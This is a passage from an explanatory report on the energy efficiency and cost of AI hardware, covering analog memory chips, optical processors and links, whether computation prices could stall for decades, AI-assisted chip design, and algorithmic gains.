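B200, 280 users: 0.84 / 280 + 0.031 = 0.034 joules

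The analog flash chip uses 26 times less energy with a single user but saves almost none with 280 users. Rubin, whose arithmetic is more efficient, would need only about 0.02 joules with 280 users. The calculation also favours the analog chip, because its figure leaves out attention and communication between chips.

Judging by these numbers, analog memory seems to suit phones, robots and other devices that serve one user at a time. It could also suit mixture-of-experts models, which need very large batches on a GPU. By contrast, for analog designs that keep reloading their weights, *IMC-CLINIC* (2026) predicts the most benefit in reading a user's text and less in writing the answer, where moving the weights reduces the gain.

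Lower electricity costs would make little difference in a data centre, where electricity is only about 7 percent of the total cost. Analog chips would have to save on hardware, for example by storing the weights so that buyers need less HBM. At B200 production costs, the HBM for 35 gigabytes of weights costs about $530. The 14,600 square millimetres of logic in the flash design would cost roughly $900 to $4,600, if the price of a 14-nanometre wafer is between that of a 28-nanometre wafer ($3,000) and a 5-nanometre wafer ($16,000). The flash memory and bonding would cost extra. But the design also includes arithmetic circuits with nearly twice the B200's peak 8-bit speed, so it could compete with a whole AI chip if its converters and control circuits became several times smaller.

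## Computing and communicating with light

Light could replace electricity in AI systems, both for arithmetic and for carrying data between digital chips. Optical processors do arithmetic with continuous signals, as analog memory chips do. Data centres already depend on optical links to carry data, but optical processors are still slower and less efficient than the best digital chips.

### How light multiplies

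The simplest optical multiplier is a modulator, a component that lets through an adjustable fraction of the light entering it. If the brightness of a beam represents an input and the fraction represents a weight, the brightness of the output represents their product. A detector adds the products by turning several beams into one current. With beams of 4 and 2 milliwatts and modulators that pass 50 and 25 percent, the detector receives 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 milliwatts.

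To multiply a list of inputs by a matrix (a table of weights), the processor splits each beam into copies, one for each output, and sends each copy through its own modulator. Brightness, like conductance, can't be negative, so a weight often takes two modulators.

Other designs use Mach–Zehnder interferometers, which split a beam in two, delay one half slightly and recombine the halves. Because light is a wave, the halves reinforce each other at one exit and cancel at the other, to a degree that depends on the delay. For a delay of φ, measured as an angle of the wave's cycle, the exits receive cos²(φ/2) and sin²(φ/2) of the light. A mesh of interferometers with adjustable delays can represent any matrix but takes up a lot of space, according to *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* (Liu, Hua and colleagues, 2026).

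Light is attractive for computing mainly because beams can cross without disturbing each other, one beam can carry many colours with different data on each, and very little energy is lost on the way. White paint, for example, multiplies the light shining through it by a random matrix with more than a million rows and columns, and the paint needs no power. Speed is a lesser attraction. *The physics of optical computing* (McMahon, 2023) reports that signals travel at about 0.4 times the speed of light in vacuum through the light channels on a silicon chip, 0.43 times through the wires on a circuit board, and 0.2 times through the wires on a chip.

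### Why larger grids use less energy

The number of photons reaching a detector varies randomly, as it does for the resist in lithography, by about √n when n photons arrive on average. Distinguishing 128 levels (7 bits) requires this variation to be about 1/128 of the signal, which takes roughly 16,000 photons. This total is the same whether the detector adds up 100 products or 10,000, so each product needs 160 photons in the first case and 1.6 in the second.

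Anderson, Ma and colleagues tested whether language models can work this way in *Optical Transformers* (2023). They ran samples of a small model's arithmetic on a laboratory setup in which light from a display passed through a screen of adjustable pixels. They then simulated complete models, some with the errors measured in the laboratory and others with only the random variation in the number of photons. With enough light, the simulated models did about as well as 8-bit digital ones, and the number of photons needed per multiplication fell almost in inverse proportion to the length of the lists being multiplied.

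Light is only a small part of the energy, however. Each input has to come from electronic memory through a converter and a modulator, and each output needs a detector and another converter. For a grid of N × N weights,

energy per product = light + (energy per input and output) / N + energy to hold the weight

Anderson and colleagues assume about 1 picojoule per bit for memory access and conversion, with 5-bit inputs and 7-bit outputs, which comes to about 12 picojoules for one input and one output. They also assume 5.6 microwatts to hold each weight and 10 billion steps a second. If no light is lost on the way, this gives:

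| Grid width N | Light | Conversion and memory | Holding the weight | Total per product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.13 fJ | 750 fJ | 0.56 fJ | 750 fJ |
| 128 | 0.016 fJ | 94 fJ | 0.56 fJ | 94 fJ |
| 1,024 | 0.002 fJ | 12 fJ | 0.56 fJ | 12 fJ |
| 10,000 | 0.0002 fJ | 1.2 fJ | 0.56 fJ | 1.8 fJ |

Nvidia's Rubin uses 200 to 260 femtojoules for an 8-bit multiplication and the addition after it, over 100 times as much as the widest grid in the table. Anderson and colleagues estimated a similar advantage of about 140-fold for a language model with 530 billion parameters. They assumed that a digital chip uses 300 femtojoules per product, which is close to Rubin's figure, so their estimate still roughly applies. But the advantage requires grids of 10,000 × 10,000 weights that take a new input every tenth of a nanosecond, and nobody has built anything close to that.

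At that width the light itself would use about 2 × 10^-19 joules per product, less than the Landauer limit for an ordinary multiplier that erases 300 bits. This is physically possible because the interference of light waves is reversible and erases no information.

### Space, memory and conversion

Optical components are much larger than transistors because light in these chips has a wavelength of about 1.5 micrometres. McMahon puts the highest density at about a million optical components per square centimetre, compared with 10 billion transistors in the same area. A 128 × 128 grid made by the American company Lightmatter measures 14 by 25 millimetres, according to Dumé (2025), in *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers*. The grid therefore holds 47 weights per square millimetre, while the flash chip from IBM and Micron holds 4.8 million.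 At Lightmatter's density, a model with 70 billion weights would cover about 1,500 square metres.

Sending light through a volume instead of along a flat chip can save space. McMahon expects that patterned surfaces could hold more than a billion weights on 100 square centimetres, so 70 billion would need about 0.7 square metres. But the weights would be permanent, as in Taalas's chips.

An optical processor with adjustable weights has to load a large model piece by piece from electronic memory, and computing with light doesn't reduce the energy those reads take. In the earlier example of a 70-billion-weight model serving a single user, reading the weights from HBM4 takes 1.7 joules per token and the arithmetic takes 0.03 joules, so eliminating the arithmetic energy would save less than 2 percent of the total. With 122 users and a one-gigabyte cache for each, it would save about 45 percent.

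Neural networks also need operations that are hard to perform with light. Between matrix multiplications, they apply a nonlinear function, such as one that sets all negative numbers to zero. Light beams usually pass through each other unchanged, which is convenient for wiring, but a nonlinear function needs one signal to affect another. Materials that make this possible with light are slow, inefficient or hard to manufacture (Zhou and Dong, 2026, *Prospects of photonic computing for artificial intelligence*). Most optical processors therefore convert the signals to digital form after every layer and back to light for the next, which can cancel the savings from the optical step.

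Many components also need constant heating to keep their settings, even when the processor is idle. Zhou and Dong suggest phase-change materials, which don't need constant heating but have the same drawbacks here as in analog memory chips. McMahon also considers more than 10 bits of precision difficult for any analog computer to achieve.

### Three machines published in 2025

In 2025 *Nature* published papers on optical machines from Lightmatter, Lightelligence and Microsoft. Lightmatter's machine came closest to a general AI chip. It ran ResNet (an image classifier), BERT (an older language model) and a program that plays Atari games, all without retraining. Liu and colleagues report that ResNet reached 97.8 percent of the accuracy it has with 32-bit arithmetic on the CIFAR-10 photographs.

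The processor has four 128 × 128 grids. According to Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer*, it performs 65.5 trillion operations a second in a 16-bit format and draws 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of optical power. The format gives each block of numbers a shared scale factor, much like Nvidia's 4-bit format. An amplifier strengthens each result before conversion, which helps the converter pick up smaller differences but risks cutting off the largest values.

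These figures imply 8 × 10^11 operations per joule. Nvidia's B200, from the generation that dominated sales in 2025, does 2.2 × 10^12 at 16 bits. (Lightmatter's figure equals one operation per weight a billion times a second, so the company may be counting a multiplication and an addition as one. Its efficiency would then double but still be lower than the B200's.)

Speed is the bigger problem. The four grids cover 1,400 square millimetres, almost as much as the B200's two dies, but the B200 does 34 times as much 16-bit work. Lightmatter's package also contains 50 billion transistors to control a million optical components, and a transistor in the B200 does eight times as much work as one of those transistors. To match the B200's speed, Lightmatter's design would need about 30 times the area of the B200's dies. Even at 28-nanometre wafer prices, that much silicon would cost around $2,000,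 more than twice as much as the B200's dies. The processor is also less efficient than the B200, so it would not recover the extra cost by saving electricity.

Lightelligence's PACE solves a different kind of task, the Ising problem, in which many variables each take one of two values, some pairs should match and others should differ, and the solver looks for the best overall assignment. PACE turns the variables into beams that are on or off, passes them through a 64 × 64 grid, compares each result with a threshold and sends the new values through again. Controlled noise helps it escape poor solutions. Each pass takes 3 nanoseconds, with an average accuracy of 7.61 bits. Liu and colleagues, who work at the company, report that PACE finds solutions about a hundred times faster than GPUs.

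Dumé reports a 500-fold advantage and a solution time of 5 nanoseconds. That time is only long enough for one complete pass, so it probably refers to a single step. PACE does about 2.7 trillion operations a second, less than a thousandth of a B200's 8-bit speed. Its advantage is the short delay of each pass, which matters when every step depends on the one before.

PACE dates from 2021, according to Lightelligence's *Nature Publishes Xizhi Technology's Optoelectronic Hybrid Computing Achievement* (2026). The company introduced a successor with a 128 × 128 grid in March 2025. Lightelligence rates newer hardware with 4-bit optical inputs at 32 trillion operations a second, which is what a 128 × 128 grid does at a billion steps a second. The optical chip's accompanying digital circuits have the same rating.

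Microsoft's machine avoids digital conversion between steps. *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues) describes a loop in which 16 tiny lamps shine through a screen of adjustable pixels onto 16 detectors. Analog electronics then apply the nonlinear function and set the lamps for the next round. Each round takes about 20 nanoseconds, and the loop repeats until the values stop changing. The machine tolerates noise because each round pulls the values back towards the same final state, but it suits only models designed to settle in this way.

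The machine holds 256 weights with 9-bit precision, or 4,096 if it runs 16 small models in turn. It classified handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, and its answers matched a digital simulation's for 99.8 percent of inputs. It also reconstructed a line of a medical test image and found the best way to settle a batch of 46 financial transactions.

Kalinin and colleagues project 5 × 10^14 8-bit operations per joule for a future version of the machine that has 100 million weights and draws 800 watts. That would be 50 to 60 times Rubin's efficiency. But the future machine would do 4 × 10^17 operations a second, 15 million times as many as the present one, which does about 2.6 × 10^10.

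### Results since then

The best-documented result of 2026 is small in scale. *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2026) describes a processor built into a standard server rack unit, using a grid with nine inputs and three outputs. The processor correctly classified 98.1 percent of handwritten digits and 72 percent of a sample of 400 CIFAR-10 photographs. A single pass had an error of 19 percent. Averaging four passes reduced this to 11 percent, at a quarter of the speed.

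Meyer and colleagues project a total power of 2.5 watts, mostly for converters and amplifiers, and 2.2 × 10^10 operations per joule. Nvidia's H200 performs about 130 times as many operations per joule at 8 bits, not counting those it skips through sparsity.

A larger grid would narrow the gap, because the number of products grows with the square of the grid's width, while the number of converters grows only in proportion to the width. If each of the prototype's 12 channels uses a twelfth of the power and nothing else changes, a grid would have to be 1,700 to 2,100 weights wide to match Rubin's 8-bit efficiency. At Lightmatter's density, it would fill about a whole wafer. Better converters would reduce the size needed, but digital chips are improving too.

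| Hardware | Optical grid | Operations per second | Operations per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightmatter (2025) | four of 128 × 128 | 6.6 × 10^13 | 8 × 10^11 |
| Microsoft (2025) | 16 × 16 | 2.6 × 10^10 | 5 × 10^14 (projection for a larger machine) |
| Meyer and colleagues (2026) | 9 × 3 | 5.4 × 10^10 | 2.2 × 10^10 (projected power) |
| Nvidia B200, 8-bit (2024) | none | 4.5 × 10^15 | 4.5 × 10^12 |
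| Nvidia Rubin, 8-bit (2026) | none | 1.7 × 10^16 | 0.8–1.0 × 10^13 |

*LightIN*, a paper from March 2026, reports 1.875 picojoules per product for a programmable optical chip with a precision of just over 6 bits. That is seven to nine times what Rubin uses, and the chip multiplies only 4 × 4 matrices.

Companies now run more demanding software on photonic processors. The German company Q.ANT ran an image-generating diffusion model on its second-generation processor in June, according to Photonics Online's *Q.ANT Runs Generative AI On Photonic Hardware*. Photonics Online's *Q.ANT Unveils NPU Gen 2+* reports that in November the company used optical Fourier transforms, which split a signal into waves of different frequencies, as part of a language model. A lens performs this transform naturally, but the transform is only part of a language model's computation. AAAS's *Introducing LightGen,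 a chip for ultra-fast, ultra-efficient generative AI* (2025) describes an all-optical chip whose developers report gains of several orders of magnitude on generative tasks.

In December 2026 the American start-up Ceres, which has $65 million in funding, announced a 256 × 256 optical processor and claimed it was up to 100 times as efficient as electronic processors. GeekRadar's *Ceres puts light to work in an AI chip* (2026) notes that the company did not name the processor it compared against or give measurements of a whole system. Even with the favourable assumptions of Anderson and colleagues, a grid of this width would use about 47 femtojoules per product, four to five times less than Rubin. A 100-fold gain would require conversion that used much less energy, or comparison with a less efficient chip.

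### Why distance favours light

Lightmatter now concentrates on moving data. In its account of the processor, the company describes connecting millions of chips as the current problem and optical arithmetic as a future prospect.

Electrical signals weaken quickly along a wire. Each metre removes the same fraction of the signal, so the loss compounds:

share of the signal that arrives = 10^(−a × L / 10)

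Here L is the length in metres and a is the loss in decibels per metre. In a cable that loses 2 decibels per metre (a made-up figure), 10 percent of the signal arrives after 5 metres and 1 percent after 10. The sender has to transmit more power, or the receiver has to amplify and clean up the weakened signal. According to McMahon, 10-gigahertz electrical signals lose about 10,000 times as many decibels per metre as light does. At that ratio to the example cable, an optical fibre would lose about 0.05 percent of the signal over 10 metres.

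An optical link uses energy mainly at its ends, where a laser and modulator turn electrical bits into light and a detector turns them back. Its energy use is nearly the same over one metre as over a hundred, so light saves energy only beyond a certain distance. Sending a bit across a chip by wire takes about 0.6 picojoules by Ho and colleagues' figures, less than current products use to convert a bit to light and back.

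### Optics beside the chip

Most optical links in data centres use pluggable modules at the edge of a server or network switch. One commercial module that McMahon cites carries 400 gigabits a second and uses about 10 watts, or 25 picojoules per bit. Before reaching the module, data must cross the circuit board as electrical signals, which takes energy and requires extra circuits to correct errors.

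Co-packaged optics shorten this path by putting the optical components in the same package as the chip. When Nvidia announced network switches of this kind in March 2025, it said a connection of 1.6 terabits a second used 9 watts, compared with 30 watts for a pluggable module, or 5.6 picojoules per bit instead of 19. Nvidia planned to have the switches on the market by 2026. Lightmatter's *Building What Comes Next* reports that the company showed four racks of production hardware for optical links in late 2025. Lightmatter says one of its links carries 16 colours of light in both directions and has eight times the bandwidth density of existing products.

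Optical switches also save energy, because they redirect light without converting it to electricity. *PsiQuantum turns its photonics know-how into an optical switch* (Downing, 2026) reports that Google's switches have 136 ports and use tiny movable mirrors. Mirrors take milliseconds to move, so they suit connections that stay in place for a while, as in a long training run. PsiQuantum, a quantum computing company, has a laboratory prototype on a chip that loses less light than its rivals but has only eight ports.

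### What optical links could save

Nvidia's Jensen Huang estimated in 2025 that a very large cluster would need six pluggable modules per GPU, at about 30 watts and $1,000 each. That comes to 180 watts per GPU, or 7 percent of the 2,500 watts per chip in Nvidia's specification for a Rubin data centre. Co-packaged optics at 9 watts per connection would save 126 watts per GPU, about 5 percent of the site's power. Because electricity makes up about 7 percent of a data centre's total cost, this would directly reduce that cost by less than half a percent.

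The modules cost more than their electricity. Six modules cost $6,000, about a tenth of the full system cost per chip, assuming a GB300 costs $40,000 and the rest of the system adds $20,000 per chip. Co-packaging can save only part of this, since it still needs lasers, modulators and fibres.

Faster links might save more by reducing the time chips spend waiting. If they let training run at 50 percent of peak speed instead of 40, the hardware cost per operation would fall by a fifth. *China supercharges AI with 100-fold faster optical chip breakthrough* (Zhang, 2026) reports a far larger gain at Peking University, where researchers connected ordinary electronic chips with an all-optical network and used specific algorithms. If the arithmetic took as long as before, the chips must previously have spent at least 99 percent of their time waiting, so we can infer little from the result about AI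 systems that already reach 40 percent of their peak speed.

Light could also connect processors to memory farther away, which would ease the shortage of space at the processor's edge. A single fibre can carry more than 10^13 bits a second, so about 15 fibres could match the memory bandwidth of a Rubin chip. But sending each bit over the link would take 5.6 picojoules, nearly twice the energy needed to read it from HBM4.

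## Whether costs could stand still for decades

No optical, analog or reversible processor is ready to take over from ordinary digital chips. That helps a pessimistic argument about the price of AI computation, which has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Transistors will soon stop shrinking.
2. No other source of improvement will replace shrinking.
3. Therefore a dollar will buy the same amount of computation for decades.

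In 2023 Constantin gave two reasons to think transistors had less than a decade of shrinking left. Silicon gates would approach 4 to 5 nanometres, where heat starts to switch transistors at random, and lithography would reach its limits around 2029. Gate pitch, the distance between neighbouring gates, has already almost stopped shrinking. But transistor density is still rising because chipmakers are making cells shorter, and they are preparing to stack transistors to increase it further.

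The claim that nothing will replace shrinking transistors overstates how much shrinking contributed to past gains. By Dally's figures, Nvidia's chips would have become 1,600 times faster since 2012 even without better manufacturing. But most of that gain came from using numbers with fewer bits and more complex instructions, which can provide little further improvement. A stronger argument that costs could stand still is that all the main sources of past gains are running out at about the same time.

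Even then, the conclusion about what buyers pay doesn't follow from premises about technology, because prices could fall for years without the technology improving.

### Savings without better technology

The largest possible saving is the sellers' margin. Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to about $196 billion spent on AI chips in 2025. Epoch AI puts the cost of the components that went into AI chips that year at about $52 billion:

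$196 billion / $52 billion ≈ 3.8

If chips sold for the cost of their parts, a dollar would buy nearly four times as much computing speed. That equals three to five years of progress at recent rates. The ratio of price to parts cost was about 5.5 in 2024, so the gap may already be narrowing.

The ratio is rough. The spending figure includes Huawei and Cambricon, while the component figure covers only Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, which raises the ratio. Two other differences lower it. Manufacturers use components before they sell the finished chips, so some of the $52 billion went into chips sold in 2026. Epoch AI's prices for Google's and Amazon's chips also leave out the margin those companies earn by renting them to customers.

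The margin also pays for research, so competition that removed all of it would slow later progress. But the $52 billion includes the margins of TSMC and the memory makers, which competition could also reduce.

The saving is smaller for a whole data centre, because buildings, cooling and networks also cost money. In the comments on *Slowdown After 2028*, one reader estimated that a data centre with Nvidia chips would cost 30 to 60 percent less if most of Nvidia's margin disappeared. Someone replied that even a 60 percent saving equals only 2.8 years of progress at 1.4-fold a year, out of the roughly 22 years that the next 2,000-fold expansion would take, according to the post.

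Large buyers are already trying to avoid paying Nvidia's margin. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026), most of OpenAI's rivals have their own chip designs or are reportedly working on them. OpenAI developed Jalapeño with Broadcom to run finished models. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) reports that the chip generates almost as many tokens per dollar as Nvidia's Rubin, partly because Broadcom takes a lower margin than Nvidia. The figures come from OpenAI. Most of the planned production is due in late 2027. The chip isn't designed for training, so OpenAI still depends on Nvidia for that.

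Chips would also stay in use longer if newer ones were no better. Suppose a buyer borrows $30,000 for a chip at 8 percent interest. Repaying the loan takes $7,500 a year over five years, or $4,500 a year over ten. Using the chip for ten years instead of five would therefore cut the hardware cost of each operation by 40 percent.

Factories get cheaper to run once their owners have paid for them. Bajarin estimates that a new N2 factory costs about $9,300 per wafer over its first five years, nearly a third of the rumoured wafer price. TSMC could later cut that amount from the price or keep it as profit. The cut would save less than 5 percent of the production cost of a chip like the B200, because the processor dies are a small part of that cost. Paid-off memory factories would matter more, since memory is the largest component cost.

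Manufacturers also cut costs as they gain experience. In many industries, cost falls by a similar percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Suppose, for illustration, that the fall is 15 percent and that factories have so far made two years' worth of chips at today's output. If output stays constant, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so they come after 2, 6, 14 and 30 years. Costs would be 39 percent lower after 14 years and 48 percent lower after 30.

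Multiplied together, the savings from lower margins, longer chip life and 14 years of learning would cut the hardware cost of an operation roughly tenfold. This assumes competition forces sellers to pass on all the savings, so it is close to the largest reduction buyers could get without better chips.

### The electricity floor

If hardware became very cheap, electricity would set the price. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 10 kilowatt-hours, or 3.6 × 10^7 joules. The most computation it can buy is therefore

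FLOP per dollar = 3.6 × 10^7 × FLOP/J

| Energy efficiency | FLOP/J | FLOP per dollar of electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly today's chips at 4 bits | 10^13 | 3.6 × 10^20 |
| Conventional chips, if wires stop getting shorter | 4 × 10^14 | 1.4 × 10^22 |
| Ho and colleagues' ceiling for conventional chips | 4.7 × 10^15 | 1.7 × 10^23 |

A B200 that runs continuously for five years performs about 1.4 × 10^24 4-bit operations. The chip costs $32,000 and the electricity $4,400, so a dollar buys about 4 × 10^19 operations. If hardware became ten times cheaper with no change in the technology, the total would fall from $36,400 to $7,600, most of it for electricity. Computation would then be 4.8 times cheaper. If that change took 30 years, the cost would still fall by a little over 5 percent a year, far more slowly than it has historically.

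Efficiency would matter much more from then on. If chips reached Ho and colleagues' ceiling and hardware were almost free, a dollar would buy about 4,300 times as much computation as it does with a B200.

The cost floor depends on the price of electricity. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, every figure in the last column doubles, though power for cooling and other equipment could halve them. Cheap hardware would also make it worthwhile to run more chips at lower voltage and speed, which saves energy.

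### The case for a stall

Chip research depends on chip sales, which may not keep growing as they have. Epoch AI expects investors to expand in steps, checking the returns before each new one. Larger projects also take longer. Buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, building a large data centre takes one to three years, and building a new leading-edge chip factory takes four to five. Epoch AI estimates that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to these delays. At OpenAI's growth rate of 2.2-fold a year, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but the delays would push it to about 2035.

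The post *Slowdown After 2028* assumes that price-performance keeps improving 1.4-fold a year after spending levels off. One reader objected that better chips have required ever more research, so if spending on chips stopped growing, research budgets would too, and the gains could drop to almost nothing. The reply was that 1.4-fold is a reference point taken from the historical trend, not a confident prediction, and that the slowdown would be worse if the trend broke. The reader conceded that sales of phones and other products might keep transistor research going.

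Past returns to research suggest that "almost nothing" is too pessimistic. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, report that each doubling of hardware research has historically brought about five doublings of FLOP per dollar. The research by Bloom and colleagues on Moore's law implies the same ratio for density, since research effort doubled about every ten years while density doubled every two. At that growth rate, all the research done so far equals about 14.4 years at the current level. If progress depends on the total, then after t years of constant effort

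gain = (1 + t / 14.4)^r

where r is the number of doublings of FLOP per dollar for each doubling of total research.

| Years | Effort keeps growing, r = 5 | Constant effort, r = 5 | Constant effort, r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32× | 14× | 1.7× |
| 20 | 1,000× | 78× | 2.4× |
| 30 | 33,000× | 280× | 3.1× |

Constant research budgets would greatly slow progress but not stop it. Progress would nearly stall only if the returns to research also collapsed, as in the last column, where the gain averages 4 percent a year. Davidson and colleagues expect the ratio to fall as chips approach physical limits, though probably not below one. The formula includes no physical limit, so the larger gains in the table are optimistic.

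The strongest reason to expect a long stall is that new technologies can take decades to reach factories. Researchers first printed patterns with extreme ultraviolet light in the 1980s, and chipmakers began using it in volume around 2019. Bennett showed in 1973 how to compute reversibly, and Vaire tested its first reversible chip in 2025. If chipmakers ran out of ways to improve present technology in the 2030s and its replacement was still in the laboratory, prices could stay nearly flat for ten or twenty years.

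Shortages could also keep prices high. Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, identify skilled labour as a bottleneck and conclude that manufacturing capacity is unlikely to allow more than 10^36 FLOP in total by 2034. Reaching that limit would take about three trillion H100s running at peak speed for ten years, so it is too high to show that costs could stall. Negele and colleagues also consider a large expansion of production plausible.

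### The case against a stall

People have predicted the end of Moore's law many times. Such predictions were already an industry joke around 2000, and transistor density rose about 300-fold over the next two decades. More recently, an industry roadmap forecast that the main dimensions of logic would stop shrinking around 2024, and Fuchs and Wentzlaff assumed that the 5-nanometre process would be the last.

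But some of the warnings were right. Until the mid-2000s, smaller transistors also ran faster. That trend ended abruptly, and clock speeds have been flat since 2004, according to Constantin. The cost of a transistor also stopped falling quickly around the 28-nanometre process. In both cases, designers made computation cheaper in other ways, mainly with parallel and specialised chips. The record therefore gives more reason to expect price-performance to keep improving than to expect any one source of improvement to last.

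For costs to stand still for decades, every alternative would have to fail for that long. Constantin lists three groups: stacking and packaging, which might raise density tenfold or more; specialised chips, which might be up to ten times faster; and devices other than transistors, with a very uncertain gain of 5- to 1,000-fold. If five independent routes to much cheaper computation each had a 30 percent chance of working within 20 years, the chance that all five would fail is 0.7^5, or about 17 percent. The real chance is higher than such a calculation gives, because the routes aren't independent. Most need the same factories, the same memory and money from the same few companies.

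Long delays between research and production can also help costs keep falling. Companies spent much more on AI chips in the 2020s, and some of the research they paid for will reach factories only in the 2030s. One reader of *Slowdown After 2028* expects unusually fast gains in price-performance before 2030, partly for this reason and partly because of falling profit margins.

### Chips designed by AI

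AI systems that design chips could make a stall less likely, because they could let research effort grow without more engineers or much more money. The best evidence from 2026 is OpenAI's report that its models sped up parts of the work on the Jalapeño chip, which took nine months to go from initial design to tape-out, the point at which a finished design goes to the factory (OpenAI, 2026).

Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* gives 18 to 24 months as the usual time to design such a chip from scratch. It notes that Broadcom also saves time by reusing circuits from earlier projects. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months from the team's first hiring to tape-out, which makes the time saved look much smaller.

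AI assistance had a modest direct effect on the circuits. According to OpenAI, it reduced the area of the chip's matrix circuits by 10 percent and of another arithmetic unit by 8 percent. Shrinking a B200's processor dies by 10 percent would save at most $96, or 1.5 percent of its production cost.

OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's older GB200 and GB300 systems on three language models. The figures that Shan and colleagues give for the next version of Jalapeño imply 1.9 × 10^13 4-bit operations per joule at peak speed, compared with 1.5 to 1.9 × 10^13 for Nvidia's Rubin. OpenAI's first chip has therefore caught up with the leading design on this measure but hasn't moved far beyond it.

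Other projects give AI a larger role but have fewer results in manufactured chips. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes an agent that turned a 219-word list of requirements into a complete processor layout in 12 hours, without human help. The design is about as fast as a low-end Intel laptop processor from 2011. It was laid out with a 7-nanometre research design kit, not for a commercial process.

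The start-up Architect Labs says its AI system designed and verified Redwood, an AI accelerator, in under two weeks from a specification by two human architects. Redwood runs AI models on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure. Peddie (2026), in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*, calls the project "a prototype and a projection".

In November the same company presented Frostbite, a CPU whose basic architecture the agents chose themselves. TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026) reports that the team deleted the agents' 141-page first specification after the first circuit design showed that many of its numbers were physically impossible. Nobody has manufactured Frostbite, but in simulation the final design was 6.0 times as efficient as a simple conventional core on the ten programs the agents had used for tuning, and 3.8 times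 as efficient on 15 programs they hadn't seen.

These tools are spreading to ordinary chip companies. Synopsys, a large supplier of chip-design software, plans to make seven specialised agents generally available by the end of 2026, according to *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (Downing, 2026).

Faster design leaves the other constraints in place. Most of an AI chip's production cost is memory and packaging, and improving memory cells or lithography requires experiments in real factories. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate hardware research later than software research because of the need for such experiments, and because specialists pass much of the knowledge to one another and it isn't available as training data. A new design can go into production within weeks, but at the rate Nvidia's sales are growing, producing as many chips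 as already exist takes about a year.

They nevertheless give a 65 percent chance that AI-driven chip research could sustain accelerating progress by itself. For that to happen, FLOP per dollar must more than double each time research effort doubles. The same condition separates slow progress from a near-stall in the table above. The 2026 projects show that AI can do a growing part of the design work, but none yet shows AI lowering the cost of a wafer or a gigabyte of memory.

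### Forecasts up to 2050

Long-range forecasts differ partly because they measure different things:

| Forecast | Quantity | Improvement | Average pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra (2020) | Price of computation | A millionfold from 2020, then level | 32% a year if it takes 50 years |
| Constantin, moderate scenario | Peak speed of one chip | 100,000-fold, 2022–2040 | 90% a year |
| Constantin, pessimistic scenario | Peak speed of one chip | 100-fold by 2030, none by 2040 | 78% a year, then zero |
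| *Slowdown After 2028* | Price-performance | 2,000-fold, 2028–2050 | 40% a year |

According to Epoch AI, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on when AI might transform the economy forecast that smaller transistors, specialised hardware and economic savings would cut the price of computation by about six orders of magnitude before it levelled off. The forecast covers the price of hardware spread over its life, but not electricity. At the usual growth rates, price-performance improved four- to sevenfold between 2020 and 2025, so a factor of at least 140,000 remains. Once electricity is included, conventional chips can improve by a factor of only 4,300. Reaching Cotra's level would take much cheaper electricity or a technology such as reversible computing.

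Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* assumes that price-performance grows 40 percent a year. From 2025 to 2050, that would multiply it by about 4,500, which comes close to the same floor. Even a forecast that people cite for its pessimism about AI progress therefore assumes nearly all the improvement conventional chips could offer. If wires stop getting shorter, the floor allows only about a 370-fold improvement, which growth at this rate would reach around 2043.

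Constantin's scenarios were too optimistic about the near future. Even the pessimistic one implies a tenfold rise in peak speed by 2026, but 16-bit speed rose only fourfold from the H100 to Rubin. The rise is 17-fold if we compare each chip at its lowest floating-point precision, but that gain depends on switching from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers. (The moderate scenario starts from "nearly a teraflop", but its total of five orders of magnitude makes sense only if it starts from a petaflop, roughly the H100's speed.)

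Davidson and colleagues allow for about a hundredfold gain from conventional chips but give no dates. That gain would take 17 years at 32 percent growth a year, or 12 years at 49 percent. These estimates make a slowdown in the late 2030s or the 2040s plausible, but none implies that it must begin now.

### Better software on the same chips

The price of an operation is only half of what an AI ability costs:

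cost of an ability = FLOP needed × price per FLOP

Better algorithms reduce the first factor. Davidson and colleagues use an Epoch AI estimate that algorithmic progress is equivalent to tripling computation each year. If that continued for ten years while hardware prices stayed flat, the cost of training a model of a given ability would fall 59,000-fold.

Algorithmic progress would probably slow, because researchers need computation for their experiments. A reader of *Slowdown After 2028* guessed, with low confidence, that if AI companies stopped adding chips and staff, the rate of progress would halve after two or three years. If it kept halving at that interval, the total gain would level off between 24-fold and 120-fold. Hardware improving at 32 percent a year would take more than a decade to match the low end of that range and 17 years to match the high end.

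Better software can also get more work out of an existing chip. Shan and colleagues saw Jalapeño's output more than double at some settings in less than two weeks through better code alone. They estimate that speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together, makes each token three to five times cheaper. OpenAI reports that AI-written code for selected parts of one model ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by human experts. Smaller models can also replace larger ones for some tasks. In 2023, Constantin gave the example of Alpaca, which came close to GPT-3 with a twenty-fifth of the parameters, although it was less flexible.

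A hardware stall would slow AI progress but might not stop it, and some of the risks would remain. Davidson and colleagues estimate that software could become about 12 orders of magnitude more efficient, though this figure is very uncertain. They give roughly even odds that AI systems improving AI software could sustain accelerating progress on existing chips. They warn that power could then become concentrated in one country or even one company, because whoever already had the most chips and the best algorithms would pull ahead. Flat hardware prices would make it harder for rivals to catch up by buying more chips.
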